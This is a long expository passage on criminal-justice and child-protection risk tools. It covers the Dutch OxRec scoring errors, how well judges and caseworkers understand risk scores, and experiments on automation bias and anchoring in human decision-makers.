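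Parliament discussed the figure without these qualifications. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Struijs, a member of parliament, spoke of errors in about a quarter of cases. Van Bruggen, the state secretary, corrected this to 21% but attributed all of it to faulty implementation. The sounder conclusion is that the errors were large enough to change many risk categories, and that nobody has yet counted how many clients they affected.

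### Why a public formula did not help

The swapped formulas in OxRec went unnoticed for seven years, even though it was about as transparent as a risk tool can be. Its developers had published the weights and formulas, and the calculation fits on a page.

The Dutch test before adoption could not have caught these errors, because researchers ran the formula on a set of records and did not test the services' own program, which probation workers used. "Validated on Dutch data" was therefore true only of the formula. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that the services had too few software tests to detect a wrong implementation. No person or committee was responsible for the risk tools, and the knowledge needed to check them was spread across three organisations.

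The errors also would not have stood out in daily work. A mistake of five or six points turns a 36% into a 31% or a 42%, and all three look reasonable for the same client. Workers could not see the weights and seldom learned who had reoffended. Someone could probably have found the swap by calculating two scores by hand, one for a long-term prisoner and one for a client outside prison, but nobody was assigned to do this.

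Workers' disagreements with OxRec might also have alerted the services to the problem. In 2023 and 2024, workers' final judgements matched the tool's category in 78% of cases, which leaves more than 9,000 disagreements a year. If experienced workers sensed that the scores were off, they should have chosen a higher category than OxRec more often for prisoners than for other clients. Sorting the disagreements by group might have revealed such a pattern, but individual workers had no way of knowing whether colleagues disagreed in the same direction.

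### What the training taught probation workers

In their training material, the services present OxRec as a supplement to professional judgement and tell workers that they may depart from it if they give reasons. A speaker on a training podcast also urged staff to use both the tool and their own assessment, but undercut this message by saying, "Your own judgement is just as reliable as tossing a coin."

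That remark was bad advice even if unaided workers do predict poorly. OxRec had an AUC of 0.68 in the Dutch test, which the inspectorate classes as limited; a coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5. The 0.68 was also for the formula the researchers had tested, not the faulty program. If workers believed the speaker, they had little reason to trust their own doubts when a score looked wrong, and the system gave them no other way to check it.

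Another passage in the podcast concerned a client whom the tool rates as low risk and the worker rates as medium. The speaker suggested checking whether the percentage was a point or two below the medium band and, if so, adjusting the professional judgement. Checking the percentage is sensible, because the category hides how close the client is to the next band. But the advice treats the score as fixed and corrects only the worker's judgement. This software's average error was also larger than a point or two.

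The program's design gave the score further weight. Workers filled in OxRec after gathering their information, saw the result, and immediately had to enter their final judgement. The program automatically copied the percentage and category into the report. The inspectorate saw a risk that workers would anchor on the number they had just seen. It also saw an increased risk of automation bias, which means following automated advice without looking for evidence against it.

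Five probation workers told the inspectorate in interviews that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, and could be decisive in doubtful cases. But some added that they still had to give full reasons and could certainly depart from its score. Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

The agreement rate of 78% does not show whether the score influenced workers' judgements either, because a worker and a formula that draw on the same criminal record will often reach the same result independently. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence on the final judgements. For violent reoffending, the score was the strongest factor. They nevertheless concluded that OxRec did not decide the outcome.

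The probation services, however, state in the Dutch Algorithm Register that there is always meaningful human intervention, and that research they commissioned shows staff working as intended. Workers consult colleagues and explain in the report why they agree or disagree with the tool. These steps guard against careless judgements about a client, but a colleague who reviews the reasoning sees the same faulty percentage and has no better way of detecting the fault.

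The inspectorate also concluded that the services did not explain OxRec well enough for staff to recognise the people for whom it was less reliable. A better explanation would not have helped workers notice the swapped formulas, but they would have known when to distrust a low score if their training had included one sentence about psychosis.

### The dispute over the neighbourhood score

In 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, had already argued that one of OxRec's inputs, a score for the client's neighbourhood, could lead to ethnic profiling. Many people with a migration background live in certain districts, so the score can indicate a client's ethnicity even though the form has no question about it.

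Seena Fazel, OxRec's developer and lead author of the studies behind it, set out the services' defence in an article with two co-authors. They argued that the Dutch version has no question about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score shifts the probabilities by only 0 to 2% on average. The minister at the time added that the score selects on socio-economic status. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out that neither reply explained why the neighbourhood score could not act as a stand-in for ethnicity.

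The claim of a small effect also weakens the case for keeping the question. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It allows a public body to use them in profiling only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. A question that barely changes the score is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially, and nobody had measured the effect of income.

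In a second parliamentary exchange, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the member of parliament Coenradie raised the opposite concern, that removing proven risk factors would make the tool less accurate. Van Bruggen accepted that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic, and said the services would remove a question only if it led to unjustified discrimination. The services could measure any loss of accuracy by estimating the formula with and without the two questions and comparing the results, but they had not done so in the five years after Van Dijck's article.

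The dispute shows the limits of checking a published formula from outside. Van Dijck could identify a doubtful question from the documentation, but the swapped formulas were in the services' own code, which the scientific publications do not contain.

### What nobody has measured

The inspectorate did not study whether the faulty scores changed the probation services' advice, or how prosecutors and judges weighed that advice. It criticised how the services used the tools but did not judge the tools' scientific quality.

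The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate. All the estimates were for general reoffending, where the errors were larger. The Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, so the total is probably higher. The count doesn't show how often judges relied on the scores, because they may have mentioned scores they didn't rely on or left out ones they did.

Struijs asked how many people who had committed serious violence were released early because of the errors. Van Bruggen replied that it was impossible to establish whether the errors had changed workers' advice, let alone courts' decisions, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards. Coenradie asked whether there were known cases of people who had wrongly received heavier punishment. Van Bruggen said no, but this is little reassurance because nobody had looked for such cases.

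Van Bruggen's argument is convincing for an individual case but too pessimistic about the whole group. If the services kept the answers that staff entered, as the inspectorate's suggestion to re-estimate the formula implies, they can rerun the correct calculation and count the clients who received the wrong category. They could then compare the advice on clients whom the error pushed across a threshold with the advice on otherwise similar clients whose category was right. This would show whether advice tended to follow the faulty category, which is what parliament wanted to know, though it would not recover any worker's reasoning.

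### Since the pause

The ministry and the probation services learned of the first findings at about the same time, in mid-2025. The inspectorate delivered its final report in December and published it on 12 February 2026, the day the services paused OxRec. Jessica Westerik, speaking for the three probation organisations, told ANP that the conclusions were confronting and valuable, and that she could imagine they would raise doubts about the quality of the tools. The three tools for sexual offenders remain in use. The inspectorate found no errors in their software, although it does not calculate the combined score that the tools' manuals require.

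The Dutch Algorithm Register lists OxRec as "In development" in an entry last changed on 16 February 2026. According to the entry, the services are repeating the Dutch validation. They have also ordered a privacy assessment, a legal requirement they had never met for OxRec. The inspectorate classes OxRec as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, while the services had maintained that it was not AI.

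The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says the services will verify the entire software before they use OxRec again. Van Bruggen told parliament to expect a progress report in autumn 2026. A new validation can show whether the formula still ranks Dutch clients correctly and whether its percentages are right. If the researchers again run the formula on their own computers, the validation won't test the program that probation workers use, so the services will need both the validation and the software check.

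## What judges and caseworkers know about the scores they use

The Dutch probation services gave their staff little explanation of OxRec. The few studies that have asked American judges and caseworkers about their own tools found similar gaps, and many of those asked did not know what went into a score. In one national survey, hardly any judges could clearly explain what an error rate is.

### Virginia's sentencing judges

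Virginia was the first American state to write risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. In 2002 its sentencing commission adopted a short worksheet for people convicted of certain drug and property offences. A probation officer usually fills in the worksheet, and a low score makes the convicted person eligible for an alternative to prison. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2018) describes a survey of the state's circuit court judges about the worksheet.

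*Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer, 2018) reports that only 29% of the judges called themselves "very familiar" with the worksheet, although courts had used it for about 15 years by then. Another 22% were "unfamiliar" or "slightly familiar" with it. The piece is a commentary for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group that criticises such tools.

The 29% probably overstates how many judges could assess the worksheet's accuracy, because the judges were rating themselves. A judge can know its layout and recommendations well without knowing how many people with a low score reoffend. Garrett and Monahan found that judges had received almost no training on the subject. In a qualitative follow-up, *Risk and Resources* (2019), Metz, Monahan and colleagues found that some Virginia judges knew the tool's benefits and welcomed them, while others knew nothing of its function or the research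 behind it.

Hostility to prediction does not explain most of this. According to *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, a strong majority of the judges agreed that sentencing in eligible cases should take account of the risk of reoffending. A minority objected, including one judge who reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." That is a view of prediction in general, which a judge could hold without having read the worksheet.

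### Judges and error rates

Judges also have to assess other kinds of statistical evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court set criteria for admitting expert testimony, and many states follow them. The criteria include the error rate of the expert's method and whether the theory behind it is falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong.

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers of scientific evidence, but only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate and 5% a clear understanding of falsifiability.

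A "clear understanding" is a demanding standard, so many of the other 96% of judges may have had a partial grasp. The survey is also 25 years old and concerned expert testimony, not risk scores. But a judge who is unsure what an error rate measures will not know to ask which one a vendor is quoting. For the invented court tool, the vendor could quote 18.75%, the share of people not rearrested who were flagged, or 60%, the share of flags that were wrong.

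Federal judges nevertheless became more likely between 1991 and 1998 to scrutinise expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared a 1991 survey with answers to questionnaires sent to all 619 active federal district judges in 1998. These judges may have understood the criteria better than the state judges in the other survey, but stricter screening is not in itself evidence that they did.

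*Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), a later survey from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, is more encouraging. It reports that judges on average still underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people and lawyers do, and less than some forensic practitioners. The judges rated DNA as the most reliable evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints as the least.

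Practice may explain some of that. Forensic evidence came up in about 37% of these judges' past cases, and opposing lawyers have a reason to attack it. Risk scores get less of this scrutiny because, as Garrett and Monahan point out, criminal justice typically has no detailed rules on peer review or judicial review of risk tools.

### How Allegheny's call screeners worked out their score

Nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County described what they knew about the AFST in interviews published in 2022. The researchers also watched screeners take 32 calls and supervisors make 14 decisions with the score. All four supervisors and four of the screeners had been in their jobs for at least five years. The interviewees remembered brief training on how to run the tool and view the result, but few could recall anyone telling them which facts it used.

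The county deliberately did not tell its staff how the AFST weights the data they enter. The tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who knew the weights would enter data strategically to get the score they wanted. The county publishes the tool's documentation online, so a member of the public who read it could know more about the formula than the workers who use the tool.

The workers investigated the tool themselves. Screeners researched a family's history and then bet informally on what the score would be. Some ran the tool without one relative, then with that relative included, and compared the results. Their conclusions were mostly sound but too general.

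| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a report raise the score | True of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower it |
| A family's contact with public services raises the score | True of substance abuse records, but records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly, and the model dropped welfare records in 2018 |
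| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong: the model has used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score, then added two to an existing case and saw the score rise. A supervisor ran the same referral several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, though the inputs had not visibly changed. Without the formula, the supervisor could not tell whether a database had updated or the software had failed. Another worker wondered whether dead relatives could affect a child's score.

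Thirteen people in one office cannot represent all child protection workers, though these were unusually experienced users of an unusually well-documented tool. By changing inputs, they could learn how the score responds but not whether the response is right, and longer practice would not change that. A screener may learn that repeated referrals raise the score, and so discount a score of 19 when separated parents keep reporting each other. That may be sensible, or it may be a mistake, because children in these families could still enter care more often than average.

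### Base rates and irrelevant numbers

A user who knows the formula can still misread the result. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement. The study's list, quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, includes anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on an irrelevant starting number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the team's experiments as evidence that judges commit the base-rate fallacy, judging how likely something is without allowing for how rare it is.

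That mistake can be large. In the earlier example of a rare event, the tool flagged 50% of the people who had the event and 18.75% of those who did not. A judge who compared only these two figures would put a flagged defendant's risk at about 73% (50 ÷ 68.75), when it is about 12%. This mistake is easier for PSA users to make than for OxRec users, because OxRec shows a probability.

Numbers that carry no information can also influence legal professionals. In experiments described in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced practitioners moved their sentences towards a sentencing demand from an irrelevant source. They did the same when the researchers told them the demand was random, and even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

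A risk score is relevant to a judge's decision, so being influenced by it is not an error in itself. But a judge may be unable to ignore the score after learning that it is wrong, and a defence lawyer cannot easily cancel its effect by offering a different number. *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, Palo Alto University's summary of research on court awards and sentences, reports that counter-demands only slightly reduce the effect of the original demand. It also reports somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. This evidence concerns sums of money and lengths of sentence, and a category such as "high risk" may not have the same effect.

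### What judges never find out

Officials who think a score is wrong are usually comparing it with their own forecast. That forecast is a poor check on the score, because officials rarely learn whether their earlier forecasts were right.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and detains 300. The police rearrest 140 of the 700, or 20%. If half of the 300 would also have been rearrested had they been released, the judge was good at identifying risky people. If only 20% of them would have been, the judge did no better than chance. The court's records are identical in both cases, because nobody can observe what the detained people would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an official's own decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed.

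Judges hear only about mistakes in releasing defendants, because a detained defendant who would have returned to court has no chance to show it. When a released defendant commits a serious crime, the case may appear in the news. A judge who learns only from such cases will tend to become stricter without becoming more accurate.

In child protection, the agency's decision can also help bring about the predicted event. An Allegheny screener pointed out that the county's involvement raises the risk of removal, since only the county can remove a child. If a screener sends a family for investigation and the county later removes a child, the screener may take this as proof that the forecast was good, though the child might have stayed at home if nobody had investigated.

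Researchers can't observe whether detained defendants would have been rearrested if released, but they can partly address this by comparing judges in courts that assign cases at random. Suppose one judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 140 of them. A more lenient colleague receives 1,000 similar defendants and releases 800, of whom police rearrest 184. The 100 extra releases brought 44 extra rearrests, a rate of 44%, which suggests that the people the two judges disagree about are riskier than the average released defendant. Researchers can't learn from this comparison about defendants whom even the lenient judge detains, so they have to test several assumptions about them.

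### New York's bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in their review. Bail decisions suit this comparison better than sentencing decisions do, because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk a defendant posed.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict mainly missed court dates, then compared its predictions with the judges' decisions. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest.

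The judges were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the current charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. For example, they would tend to underestimate the risk posed by a defendant with a long record of missed court dates who is now accused of a petty offence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that judges give the charge too much weight because it comes to mind so easily.

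A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting outcomes, also did better than the judges. It had learned their habits, including the bad ones, and differed mainly in applying them the same way every time. The judges appear to have lost more through inconsistency than they gained from information outside the record.

In simulations, the New York predictive model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. But that model was built for research and was not a tool that a court had installed. By contrast, a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the PSA and found that following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges made alone, including more false alarms. The New York result is therefore not a reason for judges in counties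 that use the PSA to defer to it.

Another objection to calling the New York decisions mistakes is that a judge who releases risky defendants may mind needless detention more than missed court dates. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges value, and still estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. This is a share of judges, not of decisions, and it does not establish that the rest predict well.

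Rambachan also found that an algorithm improved on the judges when it replaced them only in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them in every case, whether it did better depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct. This conclusion is narrower and better supported than the claim that algorithms predict better than judges.

### The dispute over immediate feedback

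Laboratory experiments avoid selective labels by asking people to predict outcomes that the researchers already know. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers with no legal training short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. The volunteers did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Critics of such tools could cite this as evidence that COMPAS added nothing.

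However, the volunteers had learned after every answer whether they were right. In 2020, Lin et al. and Biswas et al. ran similar experiments without immediate feedback, and participants predicted considerably worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the original volunteers probably did well because of the experiment's design.

That seems right as a guide to courts, since a bail judge gets no comparable feedback after each decision. But the original result still suggests that people can become reasonable forecasters, at least with a short list of relevant facts, if someone tells them how their forecasts turned out. Years of deciding cases may not have this effect, because judges rarely get that feedback.

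The experiments also made the task easier by showing participants a few relevant facts in the same order each time, while judges read police reports and victims' statements that mix useful facts with distracting ones. Neither version of the experiment tested judges at work, so a poor score for volunteers is only indirect evidence about judges.

### What officials see that the tool does not

An official's disagreement with a score can still be useful, because the official may know a fact that the tool lacks. An Allegheny screener described one case in which the AFST's score seemed high mainly because the calculation included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had raised worrying details about a visiting relative whom the tool did not count. In both cases, the workers relied on a particular fact and did not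 need to evaluate the formula as a whole.

It is less clear how often judges use unrecorded facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a Duke University study, found that small formulas built from court data could capture most of the magistrates' decisions it examined. Similarly, in older British research by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a simple rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of participants. If a few recorded facts account for most decisions, unrecorded facts cannot be making much difference in most cases. They could still decide the rest, but the Duke study also found that some judges treated similar defendants very differently, so inconsistency could instead explain the decisions that do not fit a formula.

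Angelova and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that some judges use extra information well. Among 62 judges, they identified a group who did better than the algorithm's recommendations. They then collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless. These details helped explain the better judges' decisions. Those judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which was not a good predictor of misconduct.

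Judges in both groups considered facts beyond the score, and presumably thought they had good reason to. The groups differed in which facts they used, but this pattern comes from only 62 judges and needs confirming elsewhere. A judge cannot easily tell which group he or she belongs to, for the same reason that judges cannot check the accuracy of their own forecasts.

### Knowing the blind spots

Officials may not need much mathematics to use a score sensibly. Screeners who know that the AFST predicts a child's removal within two years can see that it does not measure whether the child is safe now, which is what they usually want to know. Several of the Allegheny workers understood this, although they knew few of the model's inputs. Judges benefit similarly from knowing which facts a tool leaves out and which fact contributes most to the score.

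Age, for example, can account for much of a risk score. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin partly reconstructed the COMPAS score for violent reoffending and found, as Sawyer reports, that age made up roughly 60% of it. Eighteen-year-olds scored on average twice as high as 40-year-olds. The reconstruction is approximate, since its seven factors explained 72% of the variation in scores. Age also counts heavily in the PSA, where being under 23 adds as much to the score as three or more earlier convictions for violence.

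Youth does raise the risk of reoffending, so it is reasonable for the tools to count it. But courts also treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less culpable. A judge who sees only "high risk of violence" beside a 19-year-old's name may take it as a comment on her character and punish her more severely for her youth, which should reduce her blame. A sentence on the report stating that most of the score comes from her age would warn the judge against this.

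An official who knows that a score leaves out a relevant factor can tell which way to adjust it but not by how much. For example, a probation worker who knew that OxRec did not account for psychosis could reasonably treat a psychotic client's score as too low, but would not know how far to raise it.

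## How a score comes to be accepted without scrutiny

An official who agrees with a risk score may have compared it with the facts of the case and found no reason to depart from it, or may never have made the comparison. The file will usually look the same either way. The difference matters when the score is wrong, because an official who checks will catch some errors.

Suppose a tool recommends one of two options in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 700. An official who overrides 10% of the recommendations at random corrects 30 errors but introduces 70, leaving 660 correct decisions. A colleague who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones corrects 180 errors and introduces 70, leaving 810 correct decisions.

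| How the official treats the recommendations | Overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 0 | 700 |
| Overrides 10% at random | 100 | 660 |
| Overrides 25% at random | 250 | 600 |
| Overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones | 250 | 810 |

Two of these officials agree with the tool in 75% of cases, but one makes 210 more correct decisions than the other. The 78% agreement between Dutch probation workers and OxRec could likewise reflect good or bad judgement.

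When a decision has only two options, overriding the tool increases the number of correct decisions if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake. An official who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones therefore does best to follow them all, as long as the tool is right more often than not. That choice is reasonable, but it provides no safeguard against the tool's errors.

Because agreement rates reveal so little, experimenters plant wrong advice among the right and count how many people follow it.

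### Wrong prompts in a flight simulator

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, while the rest had only their gauges and a map. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

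Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong prompt for another six. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), although the instruments contradicted them. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

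On average, these students guessed that about 82% of the computer's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They knew that it made mistakes and had a perfectly accurate instrument in front of them, but they often failed to act on what the instrument showed. This is automation bias, and the experiment suggests that people can be prone to it even when they underrate the machine.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The 1999 paper's abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but they did so only on the events where the aid failed.

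A risk tool serves its users less well, because it is wrong more often. The hypothetical court tool described earlier was wrong in 25% of all cases and in 60% of the cases it flagged. Judges also have no equivalent of the reliable gauge, since nothing in the courtroom shows a defendant's true risk. They can check a pending charge against the court record, but the experiment suggests that many would not.

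Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The same pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown. Asking officials is therefore a poor way to find out whether they follow scores uncritically.

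Skitka and her colleagues offered several explanations for the errors. People choose the option that takes the least thought. They put less effort into a task they share, even with a computer, and feel less responsible for the result. Some also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. All of these explanations could apply to a probation office, but the experiment did not test which of them caused the errors.

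### Workload, anchoring and precise numbers

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when they are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The students in the simulator, for example, had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick throughout. A call screener who is questioning a caller, searching databases and watching a queue is in a similar position. If competition for attention is the cause, the same official should check fewer scores on a busy day than on a quiet one.

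An inattentive official may not open the file, may read it but discount whatever contradicts the score, or may look at the contradictory fact without taking it in. A computer log records only whether someone opened the file, so an agency that relies on such logs will overestimate how much checking officials do.

Anchoring can affect even an official who does weigh the other evidence. The official starts from the score and adjusts too little. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, provide a way to measure how far a score pulls people's forecasts:

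influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

Here c is the average forecast by people who have not seen the score, t is the average forecast by people who have, and r is the tool's forecast. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the tool's forecast is 50%, and people who see the score put the risk at 40%. The influence is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means people ignored the score, and a value of 1 means they adopted it.

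An influence of 0.5 can be reasonable, since the tool may have picked up something that people missed. But an official who has learned that the 50% rests on a false entry makes a mistake by still settling on 40% instead of returning to 30%.

A precise number may also discourage questions. A forecast of 36% looks like a measurement, and a reader could assume that the tool can distinguish a 36% risk from one of 33%. OxRec's average errors were larger than three percentage points. A range such as "30% to 42%" would show the uncertainty but make the advice harder to use. False precision is a plausible reason why people accept scores uncritically, but neither the flight experiments nor Green and Chen's work tested it.

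### Experiments with forecasts about people

Green and Chen tested how people without legal training use a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Their tool, built from American court records, had an AUC of 0.67, close to that of real tools. They recruited 554 people online, who each read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or commit a crime if released. Only some participants saw the tool's forecast. The researchers knew how the cases had turned out and paid a bonus for accuracy.

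Participants who saw the tool's forecasts did not defer to them blindly. Copying the forecasts would have matched the tool's accuracy, but participants departed from them and, on balance, did worse than the tool. They were also bad at judging when to rely on themselves. The more confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been.

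Participants treated the score differently depending on the defendant's race, which the descriptions included but the tool did not use. A score higher than a participant's likely estimate had a 25.9% stronger influence when the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the tool did for Black defendants. A formula that ignores race can still contribute to unequal decisions because people choose when to follow it.

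Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) ran similar experiments in which lay participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Advice from a machine had only a small effect on their predictions. Telling participants after each case whether the advice had been right did not make them follow it more.

Both teams' volunteers read short descriptions, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A judge has more reason to be careful but also to fear blame. The results support the claim that people can misuse a score without trusting it, but they are weaker evidence of how often judges do so.

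Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This result is limited because the test would not detect people who follow bad advice from both sources equally.

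Their next experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what people already believe.

In a further experiment with Dutch civil servants, the researchers found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggested that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation may be right, but it is a guess, because no civil servants had taken part before the scandal.

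*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. The officers showed a form of selective adherence, trusting and following recommendations that matched their intuition. Officers with sound intuition could thus correct a faulty recommendation. But an accurate recommendation will do little to change an officer's biased intuition, and the officer will not notice a faulty recommendation that shares the bias.

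Selective adherence is also hard to detect in agency statistics. Suppose a tool rates 100 people as high risk in each of two ethnic groups, and its scores are equally accurate for both. An official who accepts 90 of the ratings in the first group and 60 in the second has an overall agreement rate of 75%, the same as two officials in the first table. That rate doesn't show that the official rejects high-risk ratings four times as often for the second group.

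### Whether professionals do better

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave specialists a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. One likely reason is that online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little incentive to review the advice.

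Professional training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public in an identification task with an AI's advice. On easy items where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both rates are far lower than the students' 65% in the flight simulator, which suggests that automation bias varies greatly with the task.

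These results are only mildly reassuring about judges and caseworkers. Specialists do well when they can recognise a wrong answer, but a wrong forecast of reoffending looks much like a right one. An official with 15 minutes for each case also has some of the same reasons to hurry as the online workers.

Field evidence nevertheless suggests that judges and child protection workers do not usually accept scores blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that child protection workers in a randomised trial did not mechanically follow predictions.

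### Why an official may follow a score they doubt

Automation bias is a failure to look at or weigh the evidence. But an official may weigh the evidence, conclude that a score is probably wrong, and follow the score anyway because the office makes departing from it more burdensome.

A common example is requiring written reasons, as the Dutch probation services do when staff depart from OxRec. The rule is sensible because reasons let a judge or defence lawyer examine the decision, but writing them takes time. If an official spends 15 minutes explaining each of the 250 overrides in the first table, that adds up to 62.5 hours for every 1,000 cases.

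The effect depends on whose overrides the extra work prevents. The number of correct decisions rises from 660 to 700 if it stops an official who overrides 10% of scores at random, but falls from 810 to 700 if it stops the careful colleague. A manager who doesn't know which kind of official has stopped overriding scores can't tell whether the rule helps.

Requiring judges and officials to give reasons does not guarantee that they check the score. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that holding them accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. When explaining their decisions, the pilots were also likely to "remember" signs that had not been there. An official who writes reasons after deciding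 could likewise misremember and record evidence that nobody saw.

Some agencies require a supervisor to approve an override, as Allegheny County does under its two protocols. In the first table, the careful official makes 70 mistakes in 250 overrides (28%) and 120 in the 750 cases where the official follows the tool (16%). A supervisor who reviewed only this official's overrides would check the decisions with the higher error rate but would not see the cases that contain 120 of the 190 mistakes.

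A second person may not add much scrutiny. In another flight-simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong prompts. Supervisors, unlike co-pilots, review a decision someone else has made, so the comparison is loose. But a supervisor who sees the same score as the caseworker may defer to it for the same reasons.

Fear of blame can discourage officials from overriding a score more than paperwork does. An official who followed a score can point to it if the decision turns out to be wrong, but a mistaken override looks like the official's own error. Suppose an official minds being blamed for an override four times as much as being blamed for following the score. If p is the chance that the score is wrong, the expected blame is p for following it and 4 × (1 − p) for overriding it, so overriding is the safer choice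 for the official only if p is above 80%. An official trying to avoid blame will therefore follow a score that has a 70% chance of being wrong.

Officials are also more likely to be blamed for mistaken releases, which can make the news, than for mistaken refusals, which stay hidden. Fear of blame should therefore make them reluctant to override high scores but fairly willing to override low ones, whereas trust in the tool would make them reluctant to override either.

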